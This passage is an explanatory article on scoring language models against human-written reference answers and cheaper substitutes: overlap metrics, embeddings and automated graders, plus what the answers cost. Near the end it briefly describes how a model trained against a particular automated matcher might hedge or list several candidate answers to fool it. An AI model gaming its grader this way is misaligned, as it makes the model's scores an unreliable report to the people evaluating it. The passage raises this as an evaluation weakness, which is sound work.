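# Ground-truth evaluation of language models: human-written reference answers and their cheaper substitutes

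## What a reference answer is and how it differs from other ways of scoring a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers, customers and governments test these models by giving them tasks and scoring the output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method. One way to score, as in school exams, is to compare each output with an answer that a competent person wrote and checked beforehand. Evaluators call this a reference answer, a gold or golden answer, or an answer key.

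People who build tests often say that human-written reference answers give the most meaningful measurement of a model but are the hardest to extend to more questions and subjects and to keep current. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Empirical performance evaluations*, makes nearly the same claim. It describes having a human compare the output with a golden answer as "the most capable grading method", usable on almost any task, but also as "incredibly slow and expensive". *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) makes both points about human evaluation in general.

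The claim doesn't distinguish between writing the answers and grading outputs against them. Anthropic's complaint is about the grading. *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, an essay on testing products built with language models, identifies creating the labelled test set as the main bottleneck. Both can be true, and a cheaper method may remove one task without reducing the other.

### Terms and notation

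An item is one question or task in a test, together with whatever the evaluator uses to score it. The ground truth for an item is its correct answer, or the correct score for a particular output. A reference answer is an attempt to record the ground truth, and it can be wrong. Everyday usage blurs this distinction. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* says that in standard practice, experts label examples and their labels become the ground truth. Under that practice, a model loses a point for a correct answer if the expert's label is wrong.

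The notation follows *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024). For an input x and a model m, the true score s(x, m) is 1 if the model's output is correct and 0 otherwise. An evaluator wants to know the average of s(x, m) over the inputs of interest, written E[s(x, m)].

Those inputs usually include more than the ones in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is less certain because the choice of questions adds chance variation, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

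A proxy score, s̃(x, m), is a cheap substitute for the true score, s. It can come from a proxy metric, such as a count of shared words, or from an automated grader, which is a language model instructed to score another model's output. Grader bias is the average of s̃ − s for a given model. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when both graders pass nearly everything. For example, two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 0 for those two random graders and 1 for perfect agreement.

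Meaningfulness, which testing specialists call validity, is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations, quoted in Shepard (2016), tie validity to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. For example, a score of 80% on tax questions might support the conclusion that a model answers tax exam questions correctly, but hardly support the conclusion that it can advise a taxpayer. Scalability is how slowly cost grows when an evaluator adds items, subjects, models or test dates, and a method can be cheap to extend in one of these ways but very expensive in another.

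### One item, scored by each method

The question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall, and why did the guards open the gates?" has one right answer to its first half, 1989, and many acceptable answers to its second.

A fair examiner would accept any of three explanations for the opening of the Berlin Wall. Sarotte (2018), in *The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, describes a botched press conference that sent crowds to the border, and Harald Jäger, the senior secret police officer at the Bornholmer Street crossing. Jäger phoned for instructions about thirty times, overheard a superior ask whether he was a coward, feared that he had cancer, and finally opened the gate against orders. Jäger himself gave a shorter explanation to an interviewer, in a report carried by KALW (2014), a Bay Area radio station. He said the people's will was so great that "there was no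 other alternative but to open the border". According to German History in Documents and Images' *Opening of the Berlin Wall*, thousands of people forced surprised guards to open the border.

Suppose the author of the item settles on this reference answer, and two models reply as follows:

- **Reference answer:** 1989. The guards had no orders to open the gates, but after a mistaken announcement on television the crowd grew too large to hold back.
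- **Output A:** It fell in 1989. Officers at the crossing faced so many people that they saw no other way out.
- **Output B:** 1989. The guards had orders to open the gates.

Output A is right. Output B gives the right year but the wrong reason, since Jäger's commander had told him that nothing had changed. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) told their human graders to mark a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong. Under that rule the true scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, and a careful reader with the reference answer will give those scores.

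*Exact match.* A program checks whether the output is identical to the reference answer. Neither output is, so both get 0. If the evaluator asks only for the year, both get 1. Exact match works for the year but is useless for the reason. It is also by far the most common method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found exact match in 81.3% of them, automated graders in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Reference answers are therefore common, but people rarely compare outputs with them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, warns that relying on automated scoring pushes evaluators towards questions a machine can score.

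*Word-overlap* scoring counts the words that an output shares with the reference answer. Output A has nineteen words and shares three ("1989", "the" and "no"). Output B has nine, and all nine appear in the reference answer, in the same order. Output B is wrong but scores much higher, because it repeats the first ten words of the reference answer except the "no" before "orders". Established metrics of this kind, such as BLEU and ROUGE, use more elaborate counts, but Badshah and Sajjad object that they too measure surface form, and two sentences can mean the same thing in different words.

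*A human grader with no reference answer* has to rely on what they already know. A historian of the Cold War will pass A and fail B, but someone with a vaguer memory of 1989 may find it plausible that border guards acted on orders, and pass both.

In a *user preference vote*, a user sees the two outputs side by side and picks the one they prefer. In the arena-style benchmarks that Dorner and colleagues describe, a model's score on a prompt records whether its response beat the response of another, randomly selected model, so the score depends on the opponent. Some users would choose A because it explains more, and others would choose B because it is shorter. *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* points out that people can prefer an answer that is no more accurate.

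*An automated grader with no reference answer* receives only the question and the output, like a human grading without a key. Krumdick and colleagues compare this grader to a student who could not answer an exam question and now has to grade the exam.

*An automated grader with the reference answer* is a model that takes the question q, the reference r and the candidate answer c and returns a verdict v, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes as v = LLM(q, r, c). The instructions can narrow the grader's task. Under a prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grader may pass an output only if its final answer is equivalent in meaning to the reference, and it may not use outside knowledge. This is easy to apply when the question asks for the year. When it asks for the reason, B should fail because it contradicts the reference, but a grader that reads the instructions too literally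 might also fail A, which leaves out the television announcement.

Showing graders a reference answer can noticeably change the scores they give. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), automated graders scored the same commands, issued by three models to software tools, with and without seeing the correct command. All three models scored higher when the graders could not see it. Graders may be too lenient without the correct command, or they may penalize harmless deviations from it when they can see it. The paper leans towards the second explanation, but the gap alone does not show which scores were more accurate.

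A *rubric* lists criteria that can be checked separately and assigns points to each, say two for the year, two for the pressure of the crowd, one for the announcement and one for the absence of orders to open. Output A earns four of the six points and output B earns two. Some evaluators instead write rubrics as descriptions of successive quality levels. A rubric works better than a single model answer for the open half of the question, and it gives partial credit, but its author still has to know the history.

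| Method | For each new item | For each new model | For each new test date | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grader with reference answer | An expert writes and checks an answer | A person grades every output | Someone rechecks the answers and replaces leaked items | Share of outputs that agree with the key |
| Exact match | The same, for a question with a short, fixed answer | Almost nothing | The same recheck | Share of outputs identical to the key |
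| Word overlap | The same writing and checking | Almost nothing | The same recheck | Similarity of wording to the key |
| Human grader, no reference answer | The question only | A person who knows the subject grades every output | Graders with up-to-date knowledge | Share of outputs this grader believes correct |
| User preference vote | The question only | Many votes against other models | Fresh votes | How often users prefer this model to its rivals |
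| Automated grader, no reference answer | The question only | One grader run per output | A grader model with up-to-date knowledge | Share of outputs the grader model accepts |
| Automated grader with reference answer | An expert writes and checks an answer | One grader run per output | Someone rechecks the answers and replaces leaked items | Share of outputs the grader model takes to agree with the key |
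| Rubric | An expert writes criteria and sets points | A person or grader model checks every criterion | Someone rechecks the criteria | Share of the listed points earned |

Exact match, word overlap and an automated grader with an answer key all avoid human grading, but the evaluator still has to pay for the key. Preference votes and graders without a key avoid writing reference answers. Only an automated grader without a key avoids both, and its score depends most on the grader model's own knowledge. A rubric by itself avoids neither, though a grader model can check answers against it.

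### The argument for the top rank

A reference answer sets the standard before anyone sees the model's output, so a fluent or confident reply can't influence that standard. A grader without a reference answer has to work out what's right while reading the model's reply, and can be swayed by how smoothly it reads.

Next, the standard depends neither on the model under test nor on the ability of whoever grades. A person who has never heard of Bornholmer Street can still see that B contradicts the key. Krumdick and colleagues found the same with automated graders, which agreed poorly with human graders on questions they could not answer themselves, unless they had a human-written reference. (The human graders worked from those references too, which tilts the comparison somewhat in the references' favour.)

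The score is also absolute. A model that answers 70% of items correctly gets that score regardless of how other models perform, whereas a 70% win rate depends on the opponents.

Anyone can inspect and dispute a written reference answer, unlike the unstated standard behind a vote. Krumdick and colleagues checked the model-written references in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

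If these premises hold and the key is right, the average score is a sound estimate of how often the model answers such items correctly. That conclusion is narrower than "most meaningful" suggests, because all four premises concern the scoring, not the choice of questions. If the questions are badly chosen, the score can be accurate and still measure very little. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly tested for whether they measure the concept in their name. A more basic objection is that some tasks have no answer a person could write down in advance. NIST's *Evaluation Plan* (2024) for a pilot study of AI risks even called ground-truth evaluation irrelevant for measuring the accuracy of models with so many uses.

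### The argument that it scales badly

Every new item needs skilled labour, and a new subject needs a different expert. The questions that Krumdick and colleagues commissioned on business and finance took about an hour each. Some answers go out of date. A question about the current tax threshold, for example, will need a new answer when a budget changes the threshold. Items also have to be replaced if they or their answers enter a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination, because a correct output may then show only that the model has memorised the answer. Keeping questions or answers private lowers this risk.

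None of this labour grows with the number of models, since the same key serves for all of them. The finance benchmark's 160 questions took roughly 160 hours to create, once. Grading six models on them by hand, with three people per response, took 2,880 judgements, and a seventh model would add 480 more but require no new reference answers. If a program or a grader model does the comparing, a small computing bill replaces those 480 judgements. "Least scalable" is therefore a fair description of reference answers as items, subjects and dates multiply, but not as models are added, because the expense then comes from human grading.

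## How reference answers are written and what they cost

Writing a reference answer usually takes less work than checking it. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to a post on an NYU blog by its lead author, David Rein, an expert spent roughly 30 minutes writing each question, and five other people then spent a total of about 90 minutes trying to answer it. Most other benchmark builders follow similar steps but divide the time differently.

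### From a plan to an approved item

The builders of a test first decide what it should cover, because otherwise it will cover whatever its contributors like writing about. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages. Each expert then matched their task to a government list of what people in that occupation do. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research, set a target proportion for each kind of question and, as questions came in, directed experts to whichever kinds were below target.

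Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions at the limit of expert knowledge, chose their own subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and the humanities and social sciences 9%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. The organisers wanted an emphasis on mathematics, but it makes the total score a poor guide to what a model knows about history.

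Recruitment is meant to keep out people who write plausible but wrong answers. GDPval's experts needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a subject exam followed by a trial task, which a senior expert reviewed. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had at least two qualified people in each field, so every author had a colleague who could judge the work. Rein found that the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income, so a benchmark builder has to rely on their interest in the project.

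The expert then drafts the question and the answer together. One finance question that Krumdick and colleagues commissioned for their benchmark, BFF-Bench, concerns a business that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of March in both 2024 and 2025. The model must show how the lease affects the 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which puts $7,875 in 2023. Since the business has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, it must record the other $4,875 as owed. An exact-match program would need only the final figures, but the working lets a reviewer check each step and a grader see where an output went wrong.

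A draft question must also have only one reasonable reading and be hard to answer by guessing. The telephone question names the accounting year and the standard because several answers would be defensible without them. FinFIRST required questions to specify the company, period, definition, unit and precision wherever these affected the answer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, required answers, such as very large numbers, that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics.

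Next, a second expert solves the item independently. This catches the author's mistakes, which are hard to find by rereading because a wrong answer with a tidy explanation looks much like a right one. The reviewers of *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of 928 financial research questions, redid every calculation themselves. For BFF-Bench, checkers verified every answer at least twice.

When two experts in the same field tried each GPQA question, they chose the author's answer only 65% of the time. A disagreement could mean a bad question or a mistake by the expert. Rein's team read the responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had explicitly described their own mistake. Counting those in the author's favour raises agreement to 74%. GPQA Diamond, the subset most developers use, keeps a question only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other made a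 clear mistake. Rein still expects some errors in it, since an expert can pick the right option for the wrong reason. Three people from outside the field also tried each question, to check that it was hard for anyone without the training.

Experts agree more often when they apply written rules. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of insurance claims decisions, two pairs of claims experts each judged about 5% of the benchmark without seeing its labels. The two experts in each pair agreed on about 91% of their judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. They had the full claim file and the rules in front of them, whereas GPQA's experts had to rely on their own knowledge. This agreement shows that the cases have stable answers, but checking whether the benchmark's labels match those answers takes a separate comparison.

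The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were largely not solved independently before release. Reviewers checked that questions followed the guidelines, but they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Many answers were therefore not independently checked until later audits, in which experts disputed a noticeable share of them.

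Reviewers' comments lead to revision, and the number of rounds matters. GPQA revised each question once, after the first expert had tried it, so any problem that only the second expert noticed stayed in. For example, one physics question applies a technical term to the wrong kind of object. The second expert pointed this out and proposed a corrected wording, but the question was published with the error. GDPval's tasks went through at least three human reviews and five on average. A generalist checked the format, someone from the occupation checked that a colleague could do the task with the material provided, and another expert worked with the task's writer until it was good enough. Even so, the experts who later graded the outputs considered about 8% of the tasks underspecified.

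Many builders also discard items that current models answer correctly, since an item that every model gets right can't distinguish between them. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to test their questions on several leading models. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

Because this filter removes questions that models could answer, the scores no longer show how well models do on typical questions from the field. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The filter also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against other models. Questions with wrong reference answers pass the filter easily, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Filtering therefore raises the proportion of wrong reference answers among the remaining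 questions, unless someone solves those questions independently afterwards.

Finally, organisers or senior reviewers approve what is left. The *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper gives the numbers for each stage. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Of these, 6,000 passed the first round of expert review and 2,500 went into the public set. That is 19% of the questions that reached human reviewers and under 4% of all attempts. The true acceptance rate is a little higher, because the organisers also kept a private set and some attempts may have been second tries at the same question. Few other projects publish such detailed figures on rejected questions.

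### Pay, hours and budgets

Benchmark builders report very different rates of pay for experts. Rein paid almost $100 an hour on average. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultation in China, paid $15 an hour to two experts with master's degrees in law and $7 an hour to undergraduates. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, paid physicians in Bangladesh 20 taka (less than 20 US cents) per reference answer and 5 taka per rating as validators. That was still slightly more per hour than a newly hired government doctor earns there. Dollar totals from one country are therefore a poor guide to costs in another, and hours of work are easier to compare.

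The time required depends mostly on the kind of question. BanTMedQA's physicians needed two or three minutes per answer, and each answer, written in English, served three versions of the question in different languages or scripts. A BFF-Bench question took about an hour and a GPQA question about two, validators included. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites over 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark with tasks from software maintainers. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark by four finance experts that asks models to build financial spreadsheets, reports about 2,095 person-hours for the whole project, including its scoring criteria and software, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

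As a hypothetical example, suppose an expert needs three hours to write an item, two reviewers need an hour each, and everyone earns $100 an hour. Each draft then costs $500. If half the drafts are accepted, each accepted item costs $1,000, and a 500-item test costs $500,000.

Running the model filter straight after the writing, as Humanity's Last Exam did, is a good way to save money, because trying a question on a few models costs very little and reviewers don't have to read the drafts the filter rejects. If the filter accounts for all the rejections, the cost falls to $800 per accepted item.

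Real totals are harder to find. GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at most 550 questions won anything. The other contributors worked for co-authorship of the paper, so the prize pool greatly understates the labour involved. At median US wages, the human deliverables for GDPval's 1,320 tasks, such as legal memos and spreadsheets, would have cost about $517,000 to produce, before any reviews. Most of the experts drew on work they had done in their jobs, so OpenAI may not have paid for all those hours.

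The only cost estimate for FrontierMath comes from an outsider. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, put the cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the current total as 338. At the advertised rates, 338 problems would cost between about $100,000 and $340,000, plus salaries and review.

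Machine-built items are far cheaper. *FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous financial questions, used language models to write and check the items. Computing cost 31 cents per accepted item, even though only 11.3% of candidate passages yielded one. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* turned records of people programming with AI into test tasks and kept 71.6% of the candidates. The paper compares its 1.77 "worker hours" per task with FrontierCode's 40 hours, but these workers appear to be programs running in parallel, so the comparison is between machine time and human time.

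Rein argues that questions taken from scraped data or written by models often get high agreement among experts but are less valid, because they drift away from the skill the builder set out to test.

### Grading by hand is paid for again with every model

GDPval shows how quickly the cost of human grading can overtake the cost of writing the items.

For each of the 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset, the team collected three outputs from each model and had three experts compare each output with a human professional's deliverable. That required 1,980 comparisons per model, or 13,860 for the seven models in the paper, and each comparison took over an hour. At median wages, grading one model costs at least $94,000, or around $170,000 if every comparison takes 109 minutes, the average for an expert's first look at a task. Professionals needed about 404 minutes per deliverable, so producing all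 220 took about 1,480 hours, less than the expert time spent grading a single model.

Patwardhan and colleagues name cost as a limitation of their benchmark, and they trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time (a tie set against a win or a loss counts as half an agreement). Two graders who picked winners at random would agree about half the time, so the automated grader achieves roughly three quarters of the above-chance agreement that experts achieve. It agreed less well with experts on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, which matters because the grader was based on an OpenAI model. The team also excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably. They offer the grader as a cheaper substitute but still recommend human experts. It saves nearly all of the cost per model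 but none of the cost of the 220 deliverables, since it uses them in its comparisons.

### Why the cost rises as models improve

An author has to write a question that they can answer correctly but the best models can't. As models improve, fewer people can do this, and those people are harder to recruit.

More drafts fail too. If only one draft in ten survives in the illustrative budget, an accepted item costs $5,000 instead of $1,000, or $3,200 if the model filter comes before the reviews. Items that once passed also stop being useful. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of a programming benchmark, has 642 tasks, and the leading models solve about 99% of them. A subset of 51 tasks, chosen using model failures and another round of expert audits, still clearly separates the leading models from the rest. About twelve tasks had to be prepared and checked for each one in that subset.

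Checking also becomes more expensive. FrontierMath's problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve, so an independent solution can cost as much as a careful draft. At $100 an hour, two working days cost $1,600, while the illustrative budget allows $100 for a review. Besiroglu and colleagues had every problem peer-reviewed and a random sample reviewed a second time. They found errors in about one in 20 of the sampled problems, but later corrections affected a much larger share. When an expert disagrees with a problem's author about a problem this hard, finding out who is right takes still more expert time.

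In a 2026 podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research institute Epoch AI, agrees that benchmarks become more expensive as AI takes on more impressive tasks. He guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval. He thinks the expense is justified as long as people care enough about the results, which they probably will as models become more powerful. Greg Burnham, who also builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, points out that GPQA took more effort to build than most tests of its time, but that the best models took about two years to reach the top of its range. He suggests testing models on a few of the hardest items before paying for the rest, in case the models can already do them.

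AI tools also speed up some of the builders' work. Adamczewski says it goes about twice as fast, though he stresses that people are bad at estimating this. But for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* spin-off of unsolved research problems, Burnham says the hard part is thinking of a suitable problem, which models do poorly, and he reviews every submission himself. Each solution also uses up a problem, and Epoch AI helps pay for new problems by charging for access to the programs that check solutions.

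In some fields, benchmark builders can avoid writing answers altogether. Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, gives a model the documentation of an existing program and asks it to write a new program that behaves identically. The original program supplies the correct output for any input, so builders can make the tasks much harder without working out the answers. But the method only works where a correct program already exists. Models had also solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

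## Comparing an output with its reference answer

Checking whether an output exactly matches its reference answer is enough only when the question has one correct answer in one wording. Most questions allow many wordings, and some allow several different answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of correct answers, A_Q, for each question Q, and the evaluator must decide whether the model's response R belongs to that set. The reference answer is often only one member of A_Q, so the evaluator has to infer whether R is correct from how it relates to that one answer.

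The comparison can reject a correct answer because it differs too much from the reference (a strict error) or accept a wrong answer because it resembles the reference closely enough (a lenient error).

### Identical text and equal values

Before checking for an exact match, a program usually normalises both texts by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and often articles, so that "1989." matches "1989". Exact match takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it rejects any answer that still differs in wording from the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested it on 141 short factual answers that human annotators had also judged. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones.

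A looser rule, containment, passes any output that contains the reference answer. On the same answers, it rejected only 19 correct ones but accepted two wrong ones. If the reference is "1989", containment also passes "not in 1989 but in 1961".

Comparisons that are too strict mark correct answers wrong, which can do more harm than lowering a model's score. Feng and colleagues used exact-match verdicts to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence. The adjusted confidence was more accurate than the original when judged by exact match, but less accurate when judged by humans. With the adjustment, a system that answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100, but only 8 more wrong ones. The reversal was much smaller on a second set of questions, where it could have been due to chance.

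Numerical answers need their own matching rules. In *Climate Finance Bench*, a test built on companies' sustainability reports, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) object that exact matching penalises a correct answer written in different units or abbreviations. A program can convert 1,200 kilotonnes into 1.2 million tonnes, then accept any value x within a set tolerance ε of the reference value a (|x − a| ≤ ε). For algebra, it can subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does for 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. Such checks are reliable enough that Chandak and colleagues treat one as the ground truth for MATH, a set of competition problems.

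They do require the program to find the final answer in the output and to do enough algebra to recognise equivalent answers. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes an Olympiad-level problem whose reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. The model answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Both give 7 for n = 4, but it took two expert mathematicians, with help from several language models, to confirm that they agree for every n.

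### Counting shared words

When the answer is a whole sentence, exact match almost always fails, and evaluators have often counted shared words instead. The best-known count, BLEU, comes from machine translation. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, it splits the output into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and measures what share of them also occur in the reference:

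p_n = matching n-grams in the output ÷ all n-grams in the output

The number of matches has a cap. If "1989" occurs once in the reference, the output gets credit for it once, however often it repeats the word. An output could still do well by offering only a few safe words, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the output, c, and the length of the reference, r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

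The standard version multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

ROUGE, a family of metrics often used for summaries, includes a recall score that divides by the size of the reference instead, and so measures how much of the reference the output covers:

ROUGE-N recall = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

Suppose the reference answer is "The wall fell in 1989" and a model replies "The wall fell in 1961". The reply is wrong, but four of its five words match, and BLEU's four precisions are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/5, whose fourth root is 0.67. The reply is as long as the reference, so there is no length penalty and the score is 0.67. The correct reply "It came down on 9 November 1989" scores zero, because only one of its seven words matches and it has no two consecutive words in common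 with the reference, which makes p₂ zero.

| Method | "The wall fell in 1961" (wrong) | "It came down on 9 November 1989" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall (single words) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 recall (word pairs) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Token F1 (harmonic mean of single-word precision and recall) | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Every overlap score in the table ranks the wrong reply above the right one, so no pass mark could accept only the right one. The scores weight every word equally, but whether this answer is correct depends entirely on the year. Even the bare reply "1989" scores badly. Its one word matches, but the brevity penalty is e^(−4), so a version of BLEU that counted only single words would still score it at about 0.02.

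BLEU nevertheless did very well in translation, the field it was designed for. When Papineni and colleagues compared it with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, the correlation was 0.99 for raters who spoke only English and 0.96 for bilingual raters. But they calculated those correlations from the average scores of five translators (three machines and two people) over 50 sentences each, and BLEU's errors on single sentences largely cancel out in such averages. With so few translators, any wide gap in quality would also make a high correlation easier to get. A metric can therefore rank translation systems well and still be useless for deciding whether one answer is correct.

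Krumdick and colleagues tested that second use on 604 pairs of responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response, and each metric was used to pick the one more similar to a human-written reference. Cohen's kappa was 0.02 for BLEU, 0.26 for ROUGE and 0.19 for METEOR, a related metric that also gives credit for synonyms and other forms of the same word. Random choice would be right half the time, so these values mean that BLEU chose correctly in about 51% of pairs and ROUGE in about 63%.

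The responses in that test were mostly worked solutions, and a wrong solution uses many of the same words as a right one. Overlap metrics may do better on other material. On the other hand, choosing between two responses is easier than passing or failing a single one, because the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much similarity is enough.

### Embeddings and trained metrics

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

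cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Comparing embeddings doesn't depend on exact wording, so "came down" can count as close to "fell". But an embedding summarises the whole text, so two sentences that differ only in a date can have similar embeddings. If the reference is "The wall fell in 1989", the wrong answer "The wall fell in 1961" may well still be closer to it than the correct answer "The wall came down in 1989".

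In the same pairwise test, the best of three embedding models reached a kappa of 0.38, or agreement on about 69% of pairs. Another scored 0.24, no better than ROUGE. Language models given the same human references and asked which response was more correct scored between 0.50 and 0.87. The references held enough information to identify the correct response in most pairs, but the similarity scores did not capture it.

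Trained metrics are closer to the task because their developers fit them to examples of equivalent and non-equivalent answers. Feng and colleagues tested BEM, a neural network trained to recognise equivalent answers, and PEDANTS, a classifier built on the rules of quiz competitions. They used 998 answers by five systems to general-knowledge questions. Two annotators each labelled 400 of the answers after looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the reference answers, and 384 received a clear verdict of correct or incorrect.

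The table shows the average score each method gave to wrong answers and the average number of points it deducted from correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both would be 0 for a perfect method.

| Method | Score given to wrong answers | Points lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Containment | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| PEDANTS | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
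| Language model, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Language model, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The trained metrics give credit to most of the correct answers that exact match rejects, but they also give wrong answers a third of the marks or more. This makes them worse overall than containment, a simple text search. Exact match does far worse here than on the 141 answers in the smaller test, probably partly because the models in that test had instructions to answer concisely.

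### Asking a language model whether two answers match

In the loosest comparison that still uses the reference answer, an automated grader decides only whether the output means the same thing. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. The grader doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can be much weaker than the model under test, but it does need to see the question. For example, "It came down on 9 November 1989" makes sense only if the grader knows what "it" is, and whether a full date can stand in for a year depends on what the question asked. Mankour and colleagues found that their grader agreed best with people when its prompt included the question.

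Chandak and colleagues compared matchers with the rule-based checker on the hardest problems in MATH, using Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. A small matcher, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97, and one with 671 billion reached 0.98. They also hand-graded responses to questions with answers in ordinary language, taken from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Matchers have become this good only recently, since one based on Llama 2, a model from 2023, performed poorly.

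Longer answers are harder to match. Reference answers in Climate Finance Bench may list several measures or combine figures from different pages, so Mankour and colleagues use three verdicts of correct, incomplete and incorrect. Their best grader agreed with human annotators somewhat more than 80% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that intermediate verdicts, such as "partial" or "less precise than the reference", changed more often than clear verdicts of right or wrong when they ran the same grader twice.

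A poor matcher can distort a comparison between models as well as lower all their scores. Ballon and colleagues had five models answer 4,181 Olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, and scored the answers with both the benchmark's original grader, Omni-Judge, and a newer general model, GPT-5 mini. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. Over the whole set, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge.

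Two mathematicians checked which grader was right on 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers where the graders disagreed. After excluding faulty problems and references, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers, some as simple as a fraction in a different form. The figure covers only disagreements, so it excludes errors that both graders made.

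Matchers may be vulnerable to a model that tries to fool them. Chandak and colleagues did not test outputs that hedge or list several candidate answers so that one might match. Instructing the matcher to fail any output that doesn't commit to one answer can handle obvious cases like these, but a model trained against a particular matcher might find less obvious ways to fool it.

### Correct answers that the key leaves out

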